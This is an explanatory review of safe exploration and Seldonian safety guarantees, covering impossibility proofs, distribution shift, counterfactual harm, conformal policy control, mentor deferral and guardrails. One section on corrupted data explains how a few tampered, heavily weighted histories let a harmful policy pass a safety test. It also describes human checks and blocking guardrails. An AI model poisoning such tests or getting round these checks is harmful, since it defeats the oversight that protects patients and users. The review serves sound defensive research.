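In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) prove that having a harmless option doesn't always remove the dilemma. In each round of their model, the agent either abstains and gets a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing brings a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. The agent knows that committing is good in one familiar situation and that similar situations bring similar rewards. When it abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have done.

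Suppose each of 1,000 rounds brings a very unfamiliar situation. In one world, committing earns 1 each time, while in another it loses 999 each time. An agent that never commits misses out on 1,000 in the good world. An agent that commits even once loses at least 999 in the bad world, and before committing it has no evidence about which world it is in. So no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall per round, compared with the best choice, will approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

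This is a worst case. In the proof, the situations become less familiar as the number of rounds increases, so the possible loss grows too. If the agent also meets situations close enough to the familiar one, it can start learning cautiously in those.

### Agents that must become optimal everywhere

One way around the Heaven or Hell problem is to require only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell meets this standard, because every action there is equally bad.

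*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even this lenient requirement is dangerous. The paper calls an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, its expected future reward approaches the best still available from its current position in every computable environment. An environment is computable if a computer program can calculate the probabilities of what happens next to any precision. This enormous class includes environments with traps that the agent can't escape.

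They prove that any event the agent might cause will, with probability 1, either happen eventually or become inaccessible, which means roughly that the agent can no longer bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which the researchers call being "incapacitated". A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom to act before it was unable to do so. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed a pen.

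The proof depends on the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose an agent tries some course of action ten times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment could be identical except that the eleventh attempt would bring maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never makes the eleventh attempt. In the second environment it therefore stays below the best available reward, which contradicts the requirement that it become optimal in every environment. The same argument works for any number of attempts, so the agent must keep trying every computable course of action forever.

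If one of those courses of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent on each attempt, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

The theorem assumes that, in the real environment, the agent can't reach a state where it gets nearly maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. An agent in such a state could stop exploring, because no alternative could be noticeably better. They add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time have the problem even without this assumption. A similar theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time. For them, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, which means that opportunities to cause it may continue but become increasingly rare.

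The requirement to succeed in every computable environment is much stronger than anything a hospital would ask for. It forces the agent to take seriously the possibility that the eleventh jump off a roof will lead to paradise. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question. The theorem does not apply to an agent with enough prior knowledge to rule out such possibilities. It also gives no timetable, since it concerns an unlimited future.

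A Seldonian algorithm that can return NSF forever is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will be destroyed. The tradeoff is that it may never find a better policy. Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of caution reasonable, and give the example of an agent that maximises its expected reward according to its beliefs. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, though the agent initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to the reward staying at 0 forever.

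Trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. This figure is an average over time in which later rewards count for less. But if the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99 per cent sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt would then lower its expected reward to at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying and will never find out if the action starts giving rewards at step 101.

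## What if the data change or the wrong harm was named?

A policy can pass a correct safety test and still do too much harm once people use it. The test estimates harm from past records, so its guarantee carries over to the future only if each kind of case stays as common as it was and keeps leading to the same results. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, point out that this rarely holds in practice, and they distinguish four kinds of change:

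- Demographic shift: the sizes of groups change, for example when a clinic starts to see more women.
- Covariate shift: people's characteristics change, but the same characteristics still lead to the same outcomes. A recession that lowers loan applicants' incomes might be an example.
- Label shift: the outcome itself becomes more or less common, as when a disease is more widespread in one region than in another.
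- Concept shift: the same characteristics now lead to different outcomes, for example because patients' natural resistance to a disease has changed.

Most real changes combine several of these.

### Changed population shares

Suppose a new policy harms 2 per cent of younger patients and 10 per cent of older ones. If 80 per cent of the patients in one hospital's data are younger, the overall harm rate is 3.6 per cent, which is within a limit of 5 per cent. In a second hospital, where half the patients are older, the same policy harms 6 per cent. More records from the first hospital wouldn't reveal this, because they would only make the estimate of 3.6 per cent more precise.

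Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, present a Seldonian method called Shifty for this situation. It needs no records from the new population, but the user must know each group's new share or a range that contains it. The method also assumes that nothing else changes within a group, so older patients at the new hospital must resemble older patients at the old one. Every group must appear in the data, because reweighting can't make up for a group with no records.

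Shifty uses importance weighting, but its weights correct for who the patients are instead of which actions a policy takes. In the simplest case, a record's weight is its group's new share divided by its old share. Here that is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older patients and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger ones. The weighted harm rate is then

0.8 × 0.625 × 2% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 10% = 6%,

which is the true rate at the new hospital. If the limit concerns only some cases, such as loan applicants who would have repaid, the weights use each group's share of those cases.

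The safety test then runs as usual on the weighted measurements. Larger weights widen the margin. With Hoeffding's inequality and δ = 0.05, a policy with no recorded harm would need about 3,700 cases to pass instead of 600.

If the user knows only a range for each share, Shifty searches for the population within those ranges that gives the highest upper bound on harm, and compares that bound with the limit. It doesn't have to divide δ among the possible populations, because only one of them is real and its bound can't be higher than the highest bound. In the example, each extra percentage point of older patients adds 0.08 points to the harm rate. With plenty of data, the policy would pass if the user could rule out a share of older patients above 37.5 per cent.

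The user can sometimes guard against a changing mix of patients more simply, by setting separate 5 per cent limits on harm for younger and older patients. The overall rate then can't exceed 5 per cent in any mixture of the two. This policy would fail that test because its rate of harm in one group is 10 per cent. Shifty is more useful when the groups whose proportions change are not the ones the limit protects.

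That was the case in its main test, which used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The fairness rules compared black and white people, while the shares of men and women changed. Giguere and colleagues ran 25 trials for each amount of data, with δ = 0.05. They used the t-test, which makes this version quasi-Seldonian. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* reports that Shifty's failure rate after the change was always below 5 per cent. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms respected the limits on the original population but often broke them on the new one. Shifty was about as accurate but needed slightly more data to return a solution consistently.

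Three fairness methods without a safety test, including Fairlearn, broke the disparate impact limit in every trial, both before and after the data changed. However, a method can fail every time by only a small amount. RFLearn, one of the three, also always broke the demographic parity limit, but by an average of only 0.0175.

A failure rate below 5 per cent in 25 trials means at most one failure. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 10 per cent would still do that well about 27 per cent of the time, so each result alone is weak evidence, though the pattern held across different amounts of data. The researchers created the shift by resampling the census records, which made their assumption about unchanged groups exactly true. This was a sensible way to test the algorithm, but it doesn't show how often real changes satisfy the assumption. Giguere and colleagues warn that the guarantee may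 fail if the assumption is false or if the new shares fall outside the user's ranges.

### A less favourable comparison

In September 2026, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon compared Shifty with several other methods, including their own, STABLE, in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. STABLE combines models trained on differently weighted populations. It is meant to keep the overall share of favourable predictions close to a target whatever the mix of groups.

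They ran each method ten times at each of ten fairness limits on census data and on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending. At some limits, Shifty returned No Solution Found in up to five of the ten runs. The models it did return were often inaccurate. Their accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent on COMPAS, and on the census data it was up to 30 percentage points below that of a model with no fairness limit.

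A third test used a real difference between populations. The researchers trained the models to predict incomes from 80,000 records of Californians and tested them on 11 other states, where between 68 and 95 per cent of residents were White. Shifty returned NSF in only one of 60 runs. The table gives averages for the runs in which the gap between racial groups in the share of favourable predictions was supposed to stay within 1 percentage point:

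| Method | Accuracy | Gap between groups | Largest distance from target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness limit | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Fairlearn | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Adjusting predictions after training | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |

Shifty was the only one of these methods whose average gap met the limit, and it did so in states it had no data from. But a model can close the gap by giving nearly everyone the same answer, and Shifty's low accuracy and its 40-point distance from the target suggest it came close to doing that. A user might prefer NSF to such a model.

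The last column is a less fair comparison because Taturyan and colleagues designed STABLE to match the target share and chose some of its settings by how well it did so on validation data, while Shifty was not designed to match it. The losses in accuracy are harder to discount, though the strictness of the 1-point limit may partly explain them, since Giguere and colleagues had found Shifty competitive as long as the limits were not excessively strict.

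Neither method deals with concept shift. If a patient takes up running and now needs less insulin, the old records describe how the patient's body used to respond, and reweighting them can't correct this. Using the solution can also change the data. Once a lender adopts a new rule, for example, applicants may change what they report to satisfy it. In both cases the user needs new data, and the old guarantee provides no way to detect that it no longer holds.

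### Corrupted data

The guarantee also assumes that the data are accurate. In 2020, Pinar Ozisik and Philip Thomas analysed what an attacker could achieve by tampering with the data used by Seldonian reinforcement learning algorithms. They found that some were extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted histories.

Importance weighting makes this possible. In the earlier example with 20 decisions, a history in which every choice was the first action had a weight of about 127,000. If an attacker adds five such histories, each with the highest possible score of 1, to 100,000 genuine ones, the t-test's lower bound on the new policy's average score rises above 1. The policy then passes however bad it is.

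An attacker has to do more work when the safety test measures harm directly. For example, if a candidate causes harm in 60 of 1,000 held-out cases, the attacker would have to hide 49 of those 60 for the candidate to pass the Hoeffding test under a limit of 5 per cent.

Ozisik and Thomas propose capping the weights, which limits how much a given number of corrupted histories can inflate the estimate. With a cap of 100, the five false histories could add at most 0.005 to the average score. The user has to supply an upper limit on how many histories might be corrupted. Capping also makes good policies look worse when they differ a lot from the baseline, so the algorithm may return NSF.

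Capping can't help if an error affects every record. A blood sugar sensor that always reads 15 milligrams per decilitre too high would make many dangerous lows look normal, and the algorithm would have no sign of the error. Corrupted data is a problem for other methods too. Taturyan and colleagues cite research showing that malicious noise in training data can significantly affect whether fairness constraints hold.

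### Harms that nobody named

Even with accurate records and an unchanged patient, a Seldonian algorithm protects only against the harms in its constraints. In the insulin study, the constraint limited only low blood sugar, and time with high blood sugar often increased.

The limit didn't cause this increase. The conventional algorithm, which had no limit, also returned policies that increased high blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues attribute the rise to the combination of this patient, the simple dose formula and the starting range of settings. Within that range, a change that reduced time with low blood sugar increased time with high blood sugar, and vice versa. The objective weighted lows more heavily than highs, so both algorithms tended to return policies that reduced lows and increased highs, and the limit didn't prevent this.

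Naming the other harm didn't produce a better policy. When the researchers limited high blood sugar instead, the algorithm always returned NSF. They call this ideal behaviour, because all 27 candidates would have broken the limit or lowered the overall score. But as published, the algorithm rejects a candidate only for failing to meet the limit, not for lowering the score. So some of the NSF results may mean only that the data couldn't confirm a reduction in high blood sugar.

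A user who limited both harms at once would also have been stuck, because no candidate could reduce one without increasing the other. Collecting more data would not have changed that. The user could have allowed a small rise in high blood sugar, considered other dose formulas, or kept the existing treatment, but couldn't tell from NSF alone which of these made sense.

Whether two limits conflict also depends on the baseline. Two limits of the form "no more harm than now" are easy to satisfy together when the current policy is bad, as it was with the much worse starting range in the insulin study. Satisfying both may be impossible when the current policy is already a reasonable compromise.

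The obvious remedy for unnamed harms is to name more of them. Dividing δ among ten limits, just as it is divided among repeated runs, less than doubles the data a Hoeffding test needs.

Requiring "no more harm than now" is stricter than it sounds. If a new policy leaves some harm unchanged, the true value of g is zero, and a valid upper bound on g will be at or below zero at most about 5 per cent of the time, even with a million records. To pass reliably, the policy has to reduce every harm on the list by a measurable amount. A user with a long list should therefore allow some tolerance, such as "at most one percentage point more than now".

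The user could also limit a broader outcome, such as emergency hospital visits. This would cover harm from low blood sugar, high blood sugar and causes nobody had thought of. But such visits are rare, so the limit takes more data, and it still misses any harm that doesn't send people to hospital.

### Better on average, worse for some

A policy can satisfy a limit on the right harm and still make some people worse off. Suppose the current treatment harms 10 of every 100 patients and a new one harms 8, so the new treatment satisfies the limit "no more harm than now". Those 8 may all be among the 10 whom the old treatment would have harmed, in which case nobody is newly harmed and two people are spared. But the harm rate would be the same if they were 8 entirely different people, who would have been fine under the old treatment.

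Separate limits for groups help only if the user can tell beforehand who belongs to the group at risk. The insulin study avoided much of the problem by using many days of one patient's records, but repeated records aren't available for something that happens once, such as an operation.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines an action as harming someone if it leads to a worse outcome for that person than a reference action would have. The harm rate is the probability of this among people with the same recorded characteristics.

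They illustrate it with four invented patients who each need treatment twice, with surgery or medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30 points, but each time it leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would have. Surgery the first time and medication the second gives 29 points and lowers the average harm rate from one half to one quarter.

With real patients, nobody can observe both outcomes. If a patient has surgery, the result of medication is unknown, and the other way round. The data show how outcomes vary after each treatment but not how the two outcomes go together in one person. Li and colleagues fill this gap with an assumed correlation, ρ (rho), between a person's two outcomes. If both outcomes follow bell curves, the harm rate is

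Φ( (average under medication − average under surgery) / σ ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a value, and σ is the spread of the difference between the two outcomes:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the outcomes under surgery and medication. For example, suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2 points:

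| Assumed correlation ρ | Share of patients harmed by surgery |
|---|---|
| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

Every row fits the same data. Researchers could not tell the rows apart by collecting more records of the same kind, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ to see how much the conclusions change.

They also assume that the recorded characteristics include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and its result. If doctors sent frailer patients to medication without recording their frailty, surgery would look better than it is. The next state and the average outcome must depend only on the patient's current state and treatment. These relationships must also stay the same over time, which rules out concept shift.

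The method subtracts β (beta) times the estimated harm rate from each outcome and then applies a standard learning algorithm. This makes harm a penalty, and a penalty's weight is usually hard to choose. The method has no safety test. Li and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the learned policy's harm approaches that of the best policy for the chosen β as the data grow, but they don't guarantee that harm stays below a limit set by the user.

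They tried the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. These are the results for ρ = 0.5:

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historical treatment | 3.35 | 38% |
| Learned without a harm penalty | 6.06 | 27% |
| Learned with β = 3 | 5.32 | 13% |
| Learned with β = 5 | 5.09 | 11% |
| Learned with β = 7 | 4.90 | 7% |

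The penalty cut estimated harm by more than half but reduced the outcome by 12 to 19 per cent. These harm rates come from the same kind of model that the method used in training, so they don't test the method's assumptions. The unpenalised policy's harm rate is 26.8 per cent at all three values of ρ that the researchers tried, although by their formula it should change with ρ. The experiment therefore seems to show how ρ affects what the algorithm learns, not how uncertain the harm rates are.

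What counts as harm also depends on the reference action. If medication is the reference, giving medication counts as harmless by definition, even for a patient whom surgery would have saved.

When a harm either happens or doesn't, an ordinary Seldonian limit gives some protection against new harm without any assumption about ρ. Everyone newly harmed by a policy counts towards its harm rate, so a fixed limit of 5 per cent on that rate means that at most 5 per cent of people are newly harmed. The limit "no more harm than now" gives no such protection when the current rate is high. If the old treatment harms 40 per cent of patients, a new one that harms 39 per cent satisfies the limit, even if all 39 per cent would have been fine under the old treatment.

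## What extra assumptions make it possible to learn new actions safely?

Old records can't show what an untried action does, and the "Heaven or Hell" problem means there is no general way to find out safely. Methods that go further than a Seldonian algorithm therefore require more from the user, which may be a policy that is already safe, an action that never does harm, a person who can take over, or some prior knowledge of where the danger is.

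### Staying near a safe policy

*Conformal Policy Control*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, assumes that the user has a safe policy and a second policy that has been trained to perform well but whose safety is unknown. The method moves from the safe policy towards the second as far as the safe policy's records allow. The user sets α, the largest acceptable average loss. If the loss is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for any other, α is the largest acceptable harm rate.

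Suppose the safe policy gives treatment A in 90 per cent of cases and B in 10 per cent, while the optimised policy gives A in 20 per cent and B in 80. A harms 2 per cent of patients and B harms 10 per cent, though the user doesn't know this. The safe policy's harm rate is then 2.8 per cent and the optimised policy's is 8.4. With α at 5 per cent, the method works like this:

1. Run the safe policy and record the results. Suppose 1,000 cases include 900 of A, with 18 harmed, and 100 of B, with 10 harmed.
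2. Choose a cap β and limit each action's probability to β times its probability under the safe policy. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With β = 1, A keeps its 0.2, because its limit is 0.9, but B drops from 0.8 to 0.1. Rescaling makes this 67 per cent A and 33 per cent B.
3. Estimate the capped policy's harm by importance weighting. Include one imaginary extra case with the largest possible weight and the worst possible outcome, to allow for the next case, which nobody has seen yet.
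4. Start with a low cap and raise it until this adjusted estimate exceeds α. Keep the last cap that passed.

| Cap β | Share of cases given B | Adjusted estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.8% | pass |
| 1 | 33% | 4.98% | pass |
| 2 | 50% | 6.5% | fail |
| 8 (optimised policy unchanged) | 80% | 9.1% | fail |

The method picks 1 from these four caps. With unlimited data and a finer list of caps, it could pick a cap as high as 1.2, where B's share is 37.5 per cent and the true harm rate is exactly 5 per cent.

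The last step is rejection sampling, which produces actions from the capped policy. The system draws an action from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability

min(1, β × safe probability / optimised probability).

With β = 1, the sampler always accepts A and accepts B one time in eight, so it needs about three draws per patient. No patient receives a rejected draw. Sampling this way avoids calculating the rescaling factor, which is impractical when an action is a whole text or protein sequence. It also lets the user change α later without retraining either policy.

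The guarantee is slightly looser than α. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and α is at most one half, the average loss is at most

α + (1 − α) × ε,

where ε (epsilon) measures how much, in relative terms, the chosen cap tends to change when one record replaces another. With α at 5 per cent and ε at 0.01, the limit is 5.95 per cent. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute over many rounds of learning. In practice the researchers treated all earlier policies as one mixture and estimated the largest weight from samples.

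### How the cap performed

The first of the paper's three main tests applies the same cautious search, without the cap, to medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model. The method deletes claims with low confidence scores, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. A stricter threshold can raise this share. For example, deleting two true claims from an answer with three true claims and one false one raises it from 25 to 50 per cent. The standard conformal method assumes that a stricter setting never increases the loss, so its guarantee doesn't apply. Over 25 random splits of the data, the new method kept the false share at or below every target. It also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, one of which was more cautious because it offers a high-probability guarantee.

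The second test was about choosing which records to learn from next. A model learns most from unusual records, but the researchers invented a rule that made those records likely to be forbidden. They used three data sets, on a robot arm, aircraft wing sections and health care use. The cap held forbidden choices to the 20 per cent limit while prediction errors fell, and in some cases the errors were lower than without a cap.

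In the third test, a small language model designed sequences as a stand-in for proteins. Each sequence had 32 positions with 32 possible symbols, which allows about 10⁴⁸ sequences, many of them invalid. Without the cap, over 80 per cent of the model's proposals were soon invalid. The cap let the user control this rate. Limits above 60 per cent improved the results slightly, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

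So the cap controls the loss, but nothing in these tests was dangerous. The losses were false claims, forbidden records and invalid sequences. The gain in the third test occurred under limits that allowed most proposals to fail.

### An average limit instead of a high-probability one

The Seldonian guarantee and the conformal policy control guarantee do not imply each other. A Seldonian algorithm bounds how often it returns a policy that breaks the limit, whereas conformal policy control bounds the loss averaged over everything that could have happened, including which records the user collected.

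Suppose 100 hospitals use conformal policy control with α at 5 per cent. Ninety get a policy that harms 1 per cent of patients, and ten get one that harms 41 per cent. Conformal policy control allows this because the average is 5 per cent, but a Seldonian algorithm with a 5 per cent limit and δ = 0.05 may exceed that limit in only about five hospitals. Now suppose 95 hospitals get a policy that harms 5 per cent of patients and the other five get one that harms everybody. The Seldonian guarantee holds, but the average harm rate is 9.75 per cent, which exceeds α.

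The paper also distinguishes certification from regulation. A Seldonian algorithm certifies the solution it returns, and if its candidate fails the safety test, the user keeps the baseline. Conformal policy control regulates a policy that somebody else trained, rejecting some of its actions to make it safe enough to use. This is a practical advantage, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. The 2015 forerunner of the Seldonian framework already mixed its candidates with the baseline when data were scarce, and a designer could also put a capped policy through a Seldonian safety test.

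### Does the cap allow exploration?

The paper's abstract describes safe exploration as possible "from the first moment of deployment". This is right in the sense that the limit applies to every round, including the rounds when the system is still learning, which a Seldonian guarantee does not cover. But it depends on having a safe policy whose average loss really is at most α.

But this exploration is limited to changing how often the system takes actions that the safe policy already takes. If the safe policy never takes an action, the cap on that action is β × 0 = 0, however large β is. The theorem requires the two policies to have the same support, and the researchers suggest ensuring this by mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimised one, so that the optimised policy gives some probability to every action the safe policy takes. Untried actions still have zero probability under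 the safe policy.

Rare actions stay rare too. Suppose the safe policy takes some action once in a million cases, and 1,000 records contain no harm and no example of that action. With α at 5 per cent, the imaginary worst case limits the largest weight to about 53, so the action can become at most about 53 times as common, or one case in 19,000. This caution is sensible, but the limit will be too loose if the user estimates the largest weight from a sample that misses the rare action.

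### Trying new actions a little at a time

An agent can learn more if it has a safe option to fall back on. Liaw and Plaut describe a group of earlier methods that also assume that the fallback stays within the limit by a known amount and that a single mistake can do only limited harm.

In the earlier example, where treatment A harms 1 per cent of patients, a limit of 5 per cent leaves room to give the untried treatment B in 4 per cent of cases. After 1,000 cases the system has about 40 records of B. If none of them shows harm, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 puts B's harm rate below about 19 per cent, and B's share can rise to about 22 per cent. (Repeated tests would have to share δ, so the real increase would be slower.)

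Unlike the cap, this approach can try actions that the baseline never takes. However, B might harm all of the first 40 patients. The approach also fails if one mistake can be arbitrarily bad, because then no share of cases is small enough to be safe.

Liaw and Plaut's own algorithm allows for such mistakes. It uses the same model as their impossibility proof, in which an agent abstains or commits and can gain at most 1 per round. Instead of limiting losses, the model assumes that the reward from committing differs by at most L × d between two situations a distance d apart, where L is a known number. Committing is worthwhile in one familiar situation, so it can't lose more than L × d at a distance d from there.

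The agent draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius of ln T, where T is the number of rounds it will run. Outside this region it always abstains. Inside, it divides the region into small boxes and commits until the evidence shows that committing does harm in that box. It stops when the following sum is below zero:

average reward so far + margin of error + largest possible variation within the box.

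If L is 1 and T is 1,000, the radius is 6.9, so no mistake loses more than about 7. Suppose the average reward in a box is −3, the margin is 3 and the variation is 0.2. These add up to 0.2, so the agent keeps committing. Once more data have reduced the margin to 1.5, the sum is −1.3 and the agent abstains in that box from then on.

Inside the trusted region, this is the opposite of the Seldonian rule, because the agent acts until the data show that acting is harmful. It accepts limited harm to gain information.

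### What abstaining costs

Regret is the total reward the agent misses by not always making the better choice. Apart from a constant factor, Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of situations outside the radius ln T).

Here n is how many numbers describe a situation, and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term is the reward lost while learning inside the trusted region. The second is the reward missed by abstaining outside it, at most 1 per round. If situations keep coming from the same distribution, the regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

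This can take a very long time. Suppose a single number describes each situation, and the constant factor and L + σ² are both 1. After a million rounds, the first term is about 1.9 per round. The bound is then useless, because an agent that never committed would miss at most 1 per round. After a billion rounds, the first term is about 0.43. If each situation takes ten numbers to describe, the bound is useless after either a million or a billion rounds. The second term can also shrink slowly. If the share of situations beyond a distance d falls only as 1/d, about 7 per cent still lie outside the region after a million rounds.

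The user has to know L, σ and T in advance, though a standard technique can remove the need for T. A wrong L is the more serious problem. When a wet road freezes, a small change in temperature makes driving much more dangerous, so a region based on a small L could include fatal situations.

Whether an error counts as catastrophic also depends on T. The trusted region grows with T because an agent that runs for longer has more time to make up a loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model the agent can make up for any error if T is large enough. The model therefore fits financial losses better than deaths.

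The agent extends an existing policy to new situations rather than trying new kinds of action, as when doctors first give children a drug they have only given to adults.

### Asking a mentor

An agent with a mentor doesn't have to find dangerous actions by trying them. Cohen and colleagues proved that agents that must try everything end up destroyed or incapacitated. They also designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert or an older system that people trust.

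Mentee starts with a set of possible environments and a set of possible mentor policies. It gives each one a probability and updates it from experience. At every step, Mentee either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the one that looks best given the current probabilities.

To decide when to defer, Mentee calculates the expected change in its beliefs if the mentor acts for the next one, two, three or more steps. The larger the expected change, the more likely Mentee is to defer. A period of m steps adds at most 1/(m(m + 1)) to the probability of deferring, so the total can't exceed 1.

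Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring approaches zero, and that Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. The first result holds because there is only a finite amount to learn. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely environments, for example, takes 10 bits of information. An agent that kept deferring at a steady rate would have to gain information forever, which it could not do. The second result holds because, once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict how well the mentor's policy would do and would notice if its own did worse.

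They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Other squares sometimes gave a reward of 1. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee received more reward than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps.

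Mentee deferred on 6.7 per cent of steps. At that rate, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day would leave 670 to a person. The rate would fall over time, but in the tests it fell slowly. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every AI system can have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows.

Mentee can take actions that the mentor never takes, which helps explain how it beat a mentor that moved at random. But these actions are unprotected, because when Mentee isn't deferring to the mentor, it takes whichever action it believes is best, and a wrong belief could lead it into a trap. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe, not the agent as a whole.

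An earlier method by Kosoy avoids this problem. Its agent takes an action in a given state only after it has seen the mentor do so. The agent can therefore never do anything that the mentor wouldn't, which is the same limitation that conformal policy control has. The method also needs an environment with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe, while Mentee works in any computable environment.

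### Rough estimates of risk

Sometimes the user can't identify a safe policy but can roughly estimate how dangerous each action might be. The system can use these estimates to set how often it checks an action, for example in a simulator or with a human reviewer, before taking it for real.

Suppose the user will accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per decision. The system could check each action with probability

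min(1, estimated risk / one in a million).

The system would then check an action 10 per cent of the time if its estimated risk is one in ten million, and every time if the estimate is one in a million or higher. The estimates must never be too low, though they may be too high. An estimate that is twice the true risk at most doubles the number of checks. But if an action's true risk is one in a thousand and the estimate is one in ten million, the system takes the action unchecked 90 per cent of the time.

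If the total overestimate stays within a constant factor and some action carries no risk, online learning algorithms can make both the number of checks and the total regret grow more slowly than the number of decisions. This holds however small the acceptable risk is, and even if an adversary chooses the situations. The system can also learn about actions that the baseline never takes, because a checked action doesn't happen in the real world.

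However, the reviewer or simulator that checks an action must be able to tell that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, not just that it went well once. The system also needs a way to get its estimates. For a completely new action, the only estimate that is certain not to be too low may be 100 per cent, in which case the system would check that action every time.

### A safety policy from simulation

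Abstaining can cause harm: a drone that does nothing falls out of the sky. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) handle such cases by training a separate safety policy before any exploration begins.

This policy learns in a simulator how to bring the system back to a stable state. The simulator can start the system in any state, even on the verge of failure, and simulated crashes do no damage. The policy comes with neural networks that estimate how long recovery will take and how close to failure the system will get on the way.

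In the second phase, a new policy learns to reach goals by trial and error. If the estimated recovery time, averaged over the worst 10 per cent of possibilities, goes above a threshold, the safety policy takes over. The new policy regains control when the estimate for its proposed action is low enough. It can try any action from which the safety policy seems able to recover, including actions that no earlier policy took.

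The researchers tested the method on a cart balancing a pole and on a simulated drone:

| | Cart | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 12 | 9 |
| Steps of exploration per run | 500,000 | 1 million |
| Most failures in any run | 27 | 7 |
| Fewest failures | 0 | 0 |

A standard method with no safety policy failed far more often than the safe method, but on the cart it reached about 98 per cent of goals, compared with 70 per cent for the safe method. Some of the goals the safe method missed were close to the edge of the track, where the safety policy wouldn't let the cart go. On the drone, the two methods had similar average success rates. With stricter thresholds, the cart never failed, but it reached very few goals.

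Most of the difference between runs came from the quality of the safety policy. With one of the four safety policies for the cart, none of the three runs had a failure, while the worst policy led to more than 25 failures. Every failure on the cart happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch came too late. In a typical case, the neural networks disagreed strongly just before the failure, which suggests that the policy had received too little training in such situations. The researchers propose using this disagreement as a warning sign.

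Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, because that would require strong assumptions about the environment and a nearly perfect safety policy. They rely on the physics being the same everywhere, so that balancing skills learned in one place work in another. The results are also somewhat flattering, since they come from the variant with the fewest failures on each machine, which was a different variant each time. Exploration took place in simulation too, so the tests don't show what happens when a real drone behaves differently from the simulated one.

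### A bound over all plausible theories

Another approach is to consider many theories of how the world works and estimate the probability of harm using the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies when this gives a valid upper bound on that probability. A guardrail could then block any action whose bound is too high.

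Each theory has a prior probability, which is updated with data to give a posterior probability. The true theory must be among those considered and have a prior above zero. If the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable. After enough data, the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm without underestimating the risk. But the theorem doesn't give how much data is enough, and an agent that learns as it acts changes the distribution of its own data, which violates the fixed-distribution assumption.

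The second result does not require that assumption. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, however long the agent runs. This is because data generated by the true theory are unlikely to count strongly against it. The guardrail can therefore ignore any theory whose posterior is below δ times its prior and use the highest probability of harm among the remaining theories.

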